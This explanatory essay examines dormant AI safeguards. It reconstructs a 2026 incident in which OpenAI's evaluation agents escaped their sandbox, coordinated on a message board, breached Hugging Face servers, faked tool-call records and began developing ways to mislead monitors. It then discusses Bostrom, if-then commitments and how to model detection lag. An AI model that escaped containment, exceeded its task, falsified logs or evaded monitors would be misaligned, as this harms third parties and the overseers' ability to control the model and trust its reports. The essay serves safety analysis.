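# Dormant AI safeguards and the period of exposure before they are activated

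## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, timed step by step

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that runs commands and uses software over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and that did most of the damage. The tasks gave each agent one target to attack, and Hugging Face was not among the targets.

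A dormant safeguard is a protective measure that exists, or that someone has promised, but does nothing until someone or something activates it. OpenAI had several protections that it had not applied to these runs, so the incident is an example of a real threat arising while safeguards were dormant. In August OpenAI published a technical report with a table of events, many of them timed to the minute (all times below are UTC). Readers can use the table to calculate how much warning each alarm gave before the harm, which people otherwise have to guess.

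### Three alarms before the breach

The agents got out through a server from which they downloaded software packages. They first wrote a file of their own to it on 20 April. In May, some agents that were stuck on tasks OpenAI had accidentally made impossible began leaving notes there for other agents, and the notes grew into a message board. Agents first used the server to reach outside hosts on 26 May at 18:24. Around that time, an internal team observed the message board and disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not report stopping anything in response.

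Training continued during the unused time, which made the threat worse. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the sequence from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. He dates the start of the persistent model's training to 11 June, when the model had access to the same server and to the messages that earlier agents had left. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind that model and found that agents went out of bounds to probe their surroundings more often as the run went on, and that the training process sometimes rewarded them for it.

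On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research environment. Responders investigated and concluded, apparently correctly, that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server on 26 June, and they kept using those rights until 4 July, when the volume of their activity took the server down.

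That outage triggered another alert on 5 July. This time responders found the administrator-level compromise. OpenAI took the server offline the same day, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the paths they had used. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not at that point know of the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, although responders had identified the board eight days earlier. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

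The repair held until 00:06 on 8 July, when agents reached the public internet again, 46 hours and 50 minutes after the rebuilt server came online (calculated). The gap is only about three hours if counted from the restart, because *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) puts the first agent runs in its data at about 21:00 on 7 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

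### The breach, and the alert that came after it

At 09:41 on 10 July, agents found valid Hugging Face user credentials exposed in public and shared them on a new message board. At 04:38 on 11 July, a Hugging Face production machine first returned internal information to them, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on a production machine. Within another 13 hours, they had administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. By the end of the intrusion, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

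OpenAI did not stop the attack because it did not know it was happening. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running simultaneously at around 01:30 on 12 July. They think an external process killed the runs, but could not establish which one or why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

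The alert that led to containment came at 12:03 on 19 July and was for unusual calls by accounts tied to OpenAI's own package server. The agents gained more access over the following hours. By 14:43 they had read 956 secrets from a cloud store, including the monitoring tool's sensor credentials. At 15:59 they gained full control of the machine running their container, and at 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account on the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. They deleted the administrator account at 00:55 the next morning.

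The agents obtained the sensor credentials 2 hours and 40 minutes after the monitoring tool's alert and almost three hours before anyone began stopping the runs. A delay in activating one safeguard can therefore expose another, although OpenAI does not indicate that the agents used the credentials against the tool.

How long containment took depends on what counts as working protection. The first stops came within six hours. OpenAI reported that all workloads of the research model's family were shut down by 23 July. It stopped all training and inference of the main model on 25 July, six days after the alert. On 29 July it found and shut down one more copy from the research model's family, which had been running at low traffic.

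The table compares the time of each alarm with 04:38 on 11 July, when the agents first affected Hugging Face's production systems. The last column, calculated from OpenAI's dates, gives the warning time, which is the time from an alarm to the earliest serious harm.

| Alarm | OpenAI's response | Warning time (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees disallowed internet access | No recorded stop | About 45 days |
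| 27 June: monitoring alert | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | About 14 days |
| 5 July: alert after the outage | Server offline and rebuilt; evaluations resume on 7 July | About 5 days |
| 19 July, 12:03: monitoring alert | First stops at 17:37 | Minus 8 days 7 hours |

These figures depend on which event counts as the first serious harm. By 08:30 on 9 July, agents had already run code inside a third party's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. If that counts as the first serious harm, the June alert came about 12 days before it and the 19 July alert more than 10 days after it. Whichever event is used, the June alert gave OpenAI ample warning, but the July alert, on which it acted, came after the harm.

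### Which safeguards were off, and why

Four protections that OpenAI runs for customers or for some of its own staff were missing from the July evaluations.

Of the four safeguards, only the classifiers were off because the test required it. Classifiers are automated filters in OpenAI's products that detect and block dangerous cyber requests. ExploitGym consists of such requests, so with the classifiers on, the test would measure the filters, and OpenAI would learn little about what the model itself can do. A developer that wants to know how strong its safeguards need to be has to run the test with the classifiers off at some point.

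The models also ran without the production system prompts, which are standing instructions for models in OpenAI's coding product to stay within bounds. Evaluations of research models used lighter, generic prompts. Auto-review was also absent. It uses a second model to check actions that need elevated permissions before they run, and to block the risky ones or ask the user.

The fourth was chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated reading of a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had long had this monitoring, but says it had concentrated on internal coding use of its frontier models rather than on research workloads. The July runs went unmonitored because OpenAI had never extended the monitor to them, not because anyone had switched it off. OpenAI gives no other reason. The argument for turning off the classifiers does not apply here, because reading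 a model's reasoning does not lower its score on a hacking test.

According to reporting by TIME and Reuters, summarised in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, OpenAI left the usual guardrails off because it expected the models to stay inside the sandbox, an isolated test environment. Reuters' sources added that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the news agency's reports contained "several inaccuracies" but named none. The press accounts fit OpenAI's own report reasonably well, except that some infrastructure monitoring was clearly running, because it produced the alerts of June and July.

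So the isolation of the test environment provided nearly all of the protection, and the people relying on it had reason to doubt it because agents had got through in May. The Decoder reports that after the incident, the research group Epoch AI concluded that independent benchmarks had already shown frontier models without safeguards finding flaws in real software and building working attacks on them.

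On 19 July responders also lacked a tool that could halt evaluations across the whole company by type of workload, agent or task. Unlike the dormant safeguards, this one did not yet exist, and OpenAI says it is now developing it.

### What OpenAI says would have happened

OpenAI's boldest claim about the missing protections is that its current chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

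Taken at face value, that is a useful amount of time. On 19 July, responders needed five and a half hours to begin stopping runs, so a page 24 hours before the first effect on Hugging Face would have left them more than 18 hours to spare (arithmetic). Other victims would have had less warning, if any. Agents entered the application on Modal about 44 hours before the first effect on Hugging Face, so a page "more than a day" ahead might have come before or after they entered.

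There are two reasons to discount the claim. First, OpenAI revised and expanded the monitor after the incident, while its researchers were getting better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A detector's result on the case that shaped it is weak evidence of how it would do on a case its builders had not seen. Second, OpenAI gives no false alarm rate. If the monitor pages staff constantly, it would have paged them before the breach too, and they might well have ignored it.

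The second claim is that production settings sharply reduce the behaviour itself. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the tendency "can drop over 100x" with the production software and system prompt. Elsewhere in the report, it calls these experiments preliminary and describes a fall to less than one per cent of the baseline. OpenAI does not publish the baseline rate or the number of runs, or say whether the models scored lower on the legitimate tasks. One would need those scores to conclude that keeping the settings on during evaluations has no drawbacks.

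A hundredfold reduction per agent would not necessarily have made the incident a hundred times smaller either. Wijk and colleagues traced the main message board to a single agent. Within hours of its first message, more than 50 others had found the board and were posting. Much depends on whether any agent starts such a process, and with tens of thousands running at once, even a rare tendency has many chances to appear.

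OpenAI adds that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested, and that its production safeguards would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe. The claim about auto-review is more informative, because the production safeguards are meant to catch hacking, which was these agents' assigned task. Those safeguards would have flagged an agent that stayed inside the sandbox as readily as one that left it.

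The company ran all of these tests itself, with hindsight, on an incident for which it was responsible. They make it plausible that active safeguards would have helped, but they cannot show by how much.

### What the outside investigators could and could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises, working mainly from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents took part in the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained the wrong way, so they searched Hugging Face mostly for clues about how the scorer worked. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check.

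The investigators' findings bear on the monitoring claim, though they did not set out to test it. The agents' written reasoning was often candid. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." The agents rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans, and when they did, the reasoning was weak. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did so. Anyone reading the reasoning would have found plenty of warning signs, but the agents were not going to alert anyone themselves.

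The record of the agents' actions was less reliable than the record of their reasoning. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the set, contained tool calls that agents had faked, so the log showed a different command or result from the real one. The investigators saw only small, obvious trials of the technique and could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, unless the monitors read a different record from the one OpenAI gave the investigators. By 9 July, agents were already developing a technique that could mislead a monitor that reads both reasoning and actions.

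OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore had almost nothing on the decision of 27 June and nothing on the response of 19 July. By agreement, they did not assess how effective the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation were. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. The investigators acknowledge that concern about discouraging future invitations influenced some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to read the transcripts, and they list this as a weakness.

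No independent party has tested the counterfactual claims. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also points out that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents and the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's post-mortem does include lines of code and evidence from its systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish such traces. European rules already require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the duty begins when a model goes on the market, which the research model never did.

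OpenAI covers the advice of 27 June in one sentence and does not explain the reasoning behind it. This is the most important omission for the timing of safeguards. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to incidents of this kind, and concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying "should have", which is stronger.

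### Missing alarms and misjudged ones

Two different failures run through this chronology, and they fall in different weeks.

OpenAI's account contains no internal alarm between 00:06 on 8 July, when agents regained internet access, and 12:03 on 19 July. The entire attack on Hugging Face took place within those eleven and a half days. Dormancy explains the lack of alarms. The monitoring tool that was running watched infrastructure, and it detected the agents again when they attacked OpenAI's own. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning might have detected them days earlier. OpenAI's claim of earlier detection is most persuasive for this period, even if one doubts exactly how much earlier it would have been.

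The failures of May and June were different. Staff investigated the alarms and on 27 June correctly identified what the agents were doing, but they let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes signs that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on". More detection might not have helped, since a chain-of-thought monitor would have given staff only another alarm. OpenAI seems to accept this, because it has paired the expanded monitor with a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes.

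The two failures may also be connected. In a test where agents are told to attack software, an alert about an apparent attack looks like the test going to plan. The responders could not tell from network scanning alone whether the agents had left their assignment. They probably could have told from the agents' reasoning, given how openly the agents discuss what was out of scope in the July transcripts. OpenAI does not offer this explanation, and the published evidence cannot confirm it. If it is right, the dormant monitor meant that staff missed an alarm in July and also lacked evidence in June that would have made the alarm they did receive easier to interpret.

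Stopping the evaluations would not have been enough by itself. OpenAI stopped them in early July, with five days to spare. It wiped the message board, closed the known holes, and restarted with models that had had access to such a board during part of their training. The models had a new one within a day of the restart. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Stopping the run on 27 June would have gained about two weeks, but only if the stop had lasted until someone with the authority to keep it in place understood what the agents had learned to do.

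## Building safeguards early and leaving them switched off

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company had a chain-of-thought monitor that it had not extended to research runs, and it had no tool for halting evaluations across the company. Extending a working monitor should take much less time than writing a new tool, and this head start is the main argument for dormant safeguards. Critics reply that the head start may be worth little, or that keeping unused safeguards may be dangerous.

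Some people would build a safeguard only once a threat is in view. This works only if the lead time, from the first observable sign of the threat to the earliest serious harm, is long enough to build the safeguard and switch it on. They tend to think that a safeguard designed before anyone has seen the threat will probably target the wrong thing and may itself do harm.

Others would build the safeguard now and leave it off. They reason that building it is slow and turning it on is quick, so building early removes most of the delay. The drawbacks of running it, such as false alarms, slower work or intrusion into people's lives, start only when someone turns it on. This position also assumes that someone will notice the threat in time to turn the safeguard on.

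The safeguard can also run all the time. This suits anyone who expects threats to arrive without warning or to go unnoticed, as the attack on Hugging Face did at OpenAI for eight days. Supporters have to show that the running costs are bearable every year, including years when nothing happens.

Whether a safeguard can be working in time after an alarm depends on the warning time W, the time B needed to build the safeguard, and the activation delay A, which is the time from the alarm to working protection once the safeguard exists. Waiting for the alarm to build the safeguard succeeds if W is at least B + A. Building it early and leaving it off succeeds if W is at least A. If W is less than A, only a safeguard that was already running helps.

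### Bostrom's argument from timing

The best-known argument for building safeguards early is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in *Global Policy* in 2019. Bostrom writes about dangerous technology in general, and AI is one of several possible sources of danger he considers, alongside biological weapons and swarms of killer drones.

Bostrom starts from the hypothesis that, if invention continues, some technology will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments gain far greater powers than they have now. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. His main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people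 would use the bomb even at great cost to themselves, and states cannot watch everybody closely enough to stop them all. Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom argues that if such a technology did appear, two capacities would together stabilise most situations: policing good enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. He pictures the policing as a tag that everyone wears round the neck, with cameras and microphones whose output software interprets in real time. This alone does not mean that anyone should build these things now, since people could reasonably wait if they could still build them once the danger was clear. Bostrom's timing argument is meant to show that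 they cannot count on being able to do so.

Global governance is slow to arrange. Somebody has to explain why the world needs an agreement, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions, and holdouts can delay the result for decades. Bostrom cites the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility but achieved only limited disarmament over several decades. Surveillance on the scale he describes would take many years to build, and winning political support would take additional time.

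Authorities might have only hours or days to act. In Bostrom's example, a leading laboratory published a paper last week, and today a blogger explains how anybody could use the result for mass destruction. In some cases the time between the danger becoming clear to everyone and protection being needed "could even be negative", because people can keep denying the danger, or because explaining it publicly would teach others how to cause it. The safeguards therefore have to exist beforehand, but they don't have to run at close to full strength. Bostrom suggests that a state could develop the capacity for intrusive surveillance and interception and keep it on standby.

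The claim about construction time is hard to dispute. The Cold War example is weaker. Bostrom treats the failure to disarm as a failure to act on a visible threat, but he reports in his notes that the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think nuclear war was very unlikely throughout. If they are right, the superpowers had less reason to hurry. He also mentions in the notes that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with ozone depletion. His example of a threat that gives hours or days of notice is invented, and he claims only that such cases are possible. A reader can accept the whole argument and still think that most threats will leave time to build safeguards.

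A negative interval is also a problem for Bostrom's own solution. A standby system removes B from the sum but leaves A. When people recognise the danger only after the deadline, W is below zero, and even a finished system is too late if it waits for their recognition. At least the part that detects such a threat has to be running already. Bostrom's solution allows this, since he proposes only that a state refrain at first from using the capabilities fully. The state might keep detection on and interception off. But that combines standby with always-on protection, and with surveillance much of the intrusion comes from the detection.

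### The danger of a finished system

In Bostrom's case, standby is attractive mainly because it avoids the harm that constant surveillance does when it works. Such surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion and prevent people with unpopular beliefs from finding refuge in anonymity. Saving money is not the reason for standby. Bostrom reckons that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the entire world population would take less than 1 per cent of world output, and the reduction in ordinary crime would plausibly more than repay it.

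Bostrom raises the objection that keeping the system off avoids only part of this harm. He quotes a 2013 passage in which Julian Sanchez, who writes about surveillance, imagines compulsory cameras in homes that the authorities can activate only with a warrant. The authorities might follow the law strictly for many years. But the system would be "difficult to dismantle", Sanchez wrote, and someone could later use it against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in their own judgement. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and concedes that building such a system creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. A government that inherited a finished system could begin total surveillance just by giving an order, whereas a government starting today would need years of conspicuous work.

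Part of his answer is to design the system so that it can operate only with permission from several independent parties, and so that decision-makers see only the information they legitimately need, with the rest redacted. Requiring more permissions can slow activation, which is a problem when hours or days matter, but a well-chosen rule need not slow it much. Suppose that five parties hold keys and that each, independently, has a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified request in time and a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive one. If all five must agree, the system starts in only 59 per cent of real emergencies. If any three are enough, it starts in 99 per cent, and abusive requests succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

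These numbers are good only if the keyholders decide independently. Panic, the first item on Sanchez's list, would affect all five at once. A determined government could also replace them. Rules have a poor record here. *Snowden showed us just how big the panopticon really was* (Sanchez, 2014) describes American surveillance on such a scale that the National Security Agency could not comprehend all the rules it was breaking. Bostrom would add cryptographic locks to the rules, which might hold up better, but he says the likelihood of achieving this in practice is another matter. His notes add that a system's flaws may become apparent only after a period of normal operation, and a system on standby has no such period.

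He also suggests that building the system in advance might reduce the risk of totalitarianism, because a well-intentioned project begun in calm times could prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. If a few great cities were destroyed, he thinks, there would probably be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

The strength of this reply depends on how reliably the calm project replaces the crude one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a crisis that leads to a crude surveillance system, and that half of such systems end in tyranny. Building nothing then carries a 5 per cent risk. A calm project with a 3 per cent risk of its own is safer if it always prevents the crude one. If it does so only half the time, the total risk rises to about 5.5 per cent, and building nothing would have been safer. A frightened government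 might well extend the system it already has, and Bostrom notes that even a system that works as intended could inspire others that lack its democratic safeguards. He thinks it might be worth accepting some extra risk of totalitarianism in return for protection against mass destruction, but he doesn't judge whether the surveillance would be desirable overall.

### Published replies

Surveillance might increase the danger even if nobody seized the system. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, argues that creeping totalitarianism would radicalise more people and so increase the number willing to destroy civilisation. He named the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. Ćirković gives no figures for how many people surveillance radicalises,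 so the size of the effect is unknown. A system that is switched off would presumably radicalise fewer people than one that is on.

He also wants researchers to map the space of possible technologies so that they can identify the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. That would lengthen the warning time and make it more reasonable to wait. He answers those who think the task hopeless with a list of confident predictions that failed, including John von Neumann's conclusion in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. But the list also supports his critics, because if von Neumann could be so wrong about computers, today's experts may leave a dangerous technology off their map.

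Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a more fundamental, political objection in *Existential security*. They are responding mainly to the scholar Nathan Sears, and treat Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example of where such thinking may lead. They use "threat" for a direct, looming danger and "risk" for a more distant condition that makes harm possible. Exceptional powers have traditionally been reserved for threats, and Hobson and Corry worry that extending them to risks, which are far more numerous, would make such powers routine. They also fear that a global security elite would make the decisions in humanity's name. Keeping the powers on standby partly answers these concerns, because they stay off until a risk has become a threat. But someone still has to declare that this has happened, and the safeguards are built while there is only a risk. Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstand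 Bostrom, whose measures he considers proportionate to the size of the threat.

A forum essay, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, opposes worldwide surveillance for now, partly because it could lead to a permanent totalitarian regime, though its author expresses little confidence in this conclusion. Bostrom himself would start with narrower measures, such as closer oversight of biological laboratories and support for better air filtration. Air filters can run all the time, and it is hard to see how a tyrant would use them against the public.

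### The same dispute about AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI policy version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Testing has also become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers may miss a dangerous ability before release. This weakens the case for waiting, which depends on the evidence arriving in time.

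AI developers already rely on something like standby when they set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards must apply. Standby can be appealing because a safeguard that is off imposes little on anyone, but a badly aimed one can still become entrenched, since budgets, staff and suppliers gather around a system whether or not it is on. Sanchez's worry about dismantling applies here even if nobody acts with malice.

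Bengio and colleagues do not recommend a policy. Their contributors include people who would resolve the dilemma in different ways, among them Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) bases its argument for early preparation on the idea of a "state of vulnerability". Society enters this state once a highly advanced AI system has, or could acquire by itself, enough ability, resources and permissions for a single malfunction to cause a loss of control, meaning that the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. This can happen before anything has gone wrong. Companies might create this state by giving capable systems broad access to high-stakes work, or the systems might expand their own access.

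Apollo Research considers it highly implausible that such systems would run for their whole service lives without a serious malfunction. It concludes that once society is in this state, loss of control will eventually occur unless countermeasures succeed. The strength of that conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance over a century. If the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total chance would never exceed 2 per cent. Apollo Research expects the risk to keep shifting, because every change in a system's abilities or uses is another "roll of the dice".

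It recommends delaying the vulnerable state by restricting what capable systems may do and where companies use them. It also recommends that institutions build up testing, monitoring and emergency response before highly advanced systems are widely used. Most of these safeguards would run continuously, but the emergency plans would stay dormant until an incident that the others had failed to prevent.

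Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI calls for such special treatment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they propose resilience as the overarching approach to catastrophic risks, which roughly means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that drastic interventions premised on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects transformative effects to unfold over decades and says of preparation for catastrophic risks that there is work to do "but we're on track".

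The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), describes the interventions that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose, which tend to restrict activity because of anticipated rather than demonstrated harms. Downes, who disagrees with the essay, summarises two further features of these interventions. They limit the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and they bypass the normal processes of governance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but want a stronger justification for it, especially where resilience could address the same risk with fewer restrictions. A reserve power to halt AI development is hard to classify by these criteria because it restricts nobody while unused, but could easily have all three features once a government invokes it in an emergency.

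Much of the disagreement is about speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the impacts may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI a normal technology. Its author thinks the policy conclusions may be correct anyway. The timing of safeguards depends less on how fast AI changes the economy than on how fast a single incident unfolds. An economy could take decades to absorb AI while a particular threat developed in weeks. At OpenAI, 82 days passed between the agents' first file on the package server and their first effect on Hugging Face's production systems. Staff needed 68 of those days to work out what the agents were doing on the server.

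The same incident offers some support for resilience. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents six days before the alert that led OpenAI to act, and its defences did not depend on anyone at OpenAI recognising the threat. A society can rely on such defences if it can recover from the damage done before they take effect.

### Comparing the costs

Whether a safeguard is cheaper to run continuously or keep on standby can depend on how much harm occurs during the window of vulnerability, the period in which a threat can do serious harm and the safeguard is not yet working. Suppose that running a safeguard continuously costs 10 units a year, keeping it on standby costs 2, and a serious threat has a 5 per cent chance of arising each year. Assume that the running safeguard prevents all the harm, while the standby version prevents only the harm that would have come after the window. If the harm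 during the window is H units, the expected annual cost of standby is 2 + 0.05 × H.

| Harm during the window | Standby | Always-on | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 10 | Standby |
| 160 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 1,000 | 52 | 10 | Always-on |

Waiting to build a safeguard uses no resources until a threat arrives, but the period of exposure then includes the time needed to build it. If the harm during exposure is 100 with a safeguard on standby, waiting is better only if the harm during its longer exposure stays below 140.

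These sums leave out misuse. A running surveillance system is probably easier to misuse than an idle one, so Sanchez's objection is mainly a reason to build nothing. Suppose that either system carries a 0.1 per cent chance each year of misuse that does 10,000 of harm. This adds 10 a year to the expected harm of each, so the choice between them stays the same. Waiting becomes much more attractive, and with the standby harm still at 100, it has the lowest total unless more than 340 of harm occurs during its longer window.

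A developer can measure some of these inputs, such as what a monitor costs to run and how much staff time its false alarms take up. Software that only reads what a model writes may often cost little to run. If always-on protection cost 3 a year instead of 10, it would be cheaper than standby whenever the harm during the window exceeded 20. Lost privacy and abandoned research are much harder to value because people disagree about what they are worth.

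Nobody can yet give a good estimate of the yearly chance of a serious AI threat. Bostrom reports wide disagreement even about the chance of nuclear war, where scholars have decades of near misses to study. One estimate puts the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would avoid nuclear war below 50 per cent. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis alone had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war, while Waltz and Mueller think the probability was always very low. Far smaller disagreements would matter in the example, where always-on protection becomes the better option once the yearly chance of a threat passes 8 per cent if the harm is 100, or 0.8 per cent if the harm is 1,000.

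The harm during the window is probably the hardest input to estimate. It depends on how late people notice the threat, how long activation takes and how fast the damage grows, and nobody has observed a loss of control on the scale that most worries Apollo Research. An average can also hide how severe such an event would be. In the example, most of the standby cost of 52 a year comes from a loss of 1,000 about once every twenty years, and spreading that loss over many years makes sense only if society could survive it.

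## How triggers are set and how late they fire

A trigger is the observation or threshold that should start the activation of a safeguard. It can fire long after a model has become dangerous. How late people notice a threat depends partly on what they have agreed to look for. AI developers have mostly agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, and some researchers want them to watch for dangerous behaviour as well. The company that wrote a trigger can also change it before it fires.

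### If-then commitments

Developers usually state their capability thresholds as if-then commitments. They promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay releasing or developing the model until the safeguards are ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, argues for it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

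His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the trigger if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. Once a model meets the trigger, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from getting this advice. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot manage this should not release the model or even keep it.

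The arrangement is appealing because most of the burden applies only if the danger appears. People who expect such models within a year can agree to the same commitment as people who never expect them, since the sceptics expect it to require little beyond testing. Karnofsky also thinks it helps companies plan, because a company that forecasts the ability for a given year knows to have its security ready by then.

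A company may have built the safeguards already and left them off, or it may only have promised to build them. If it has only promised, it has to build them after the trigger fires, and the commitment protects people in the meantime only if the company keeps its promise to delay.

Karnofsky does not expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wants regulation in the long run. For now he suggests an escape clause that lets a company drop its commitments if a rival that does not follow them is close to building more capable models. This is reasonable for any one company, but if every company has such a clause, a single careless developer can release all the others from their commitments.

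It is also hard to measure whether a model has reached a threshold. Nobody can directly test whether a model meets the trigger in Karnofsky's example, because the participants would have to make and release a weapon. Testers can have volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests are much easier than the real task and may only ask the model questions about chemistry or biology. If a model answers badly, the developer can rule out that it meets the trigger, since it would probably make a poor adviser, but good answers don't establish that it would make a good one.

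Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests for biology risk. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes are not enough to argue that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

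Karnofsky proposes a buffer to deal with uncertain tests. The developer would activate the safeguards when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is fairly near, without waiting for proof that the model has it. The size of the buffer needed depends on how good the tests are.

### The lag between crossing a threshold and detecting it

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how testing can underestimate an AI system's danger. The model places every system on a single scale of danger, with tests spread along it that can each detect one level. A test never detects a level that the system has not reached, and it detects a level that the system has reached only some of the time. The testers' estimate of danger is the highest level that any test has detected, so it is never above the true level and usually below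 it.

The testers fail to notice that a system has crossed a threshold only if every test between the threshold and the system's true level misses. Suppose that the tests have a constant sensitivity k. Over a tiny step of width d along the scale, the chance of a miss is then 1 − k × d. Multiplying the chances for all the steps gives exp(−k × overshoot), where the overshoot is how far the system has passed the threshold. The chance that the testers have noticed is therefore

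P = 1 − exp(−k × overshoot).

With k at 0.5, this chance reaches 50 per cent at an overshoot of 1.39 and 90 per cent at 4.6. If capability grows by 2 units a year, the testers' chance of noticing reaches 50 per cent about 8 months after the crossing, and 90 per cent only after 2.3 years.

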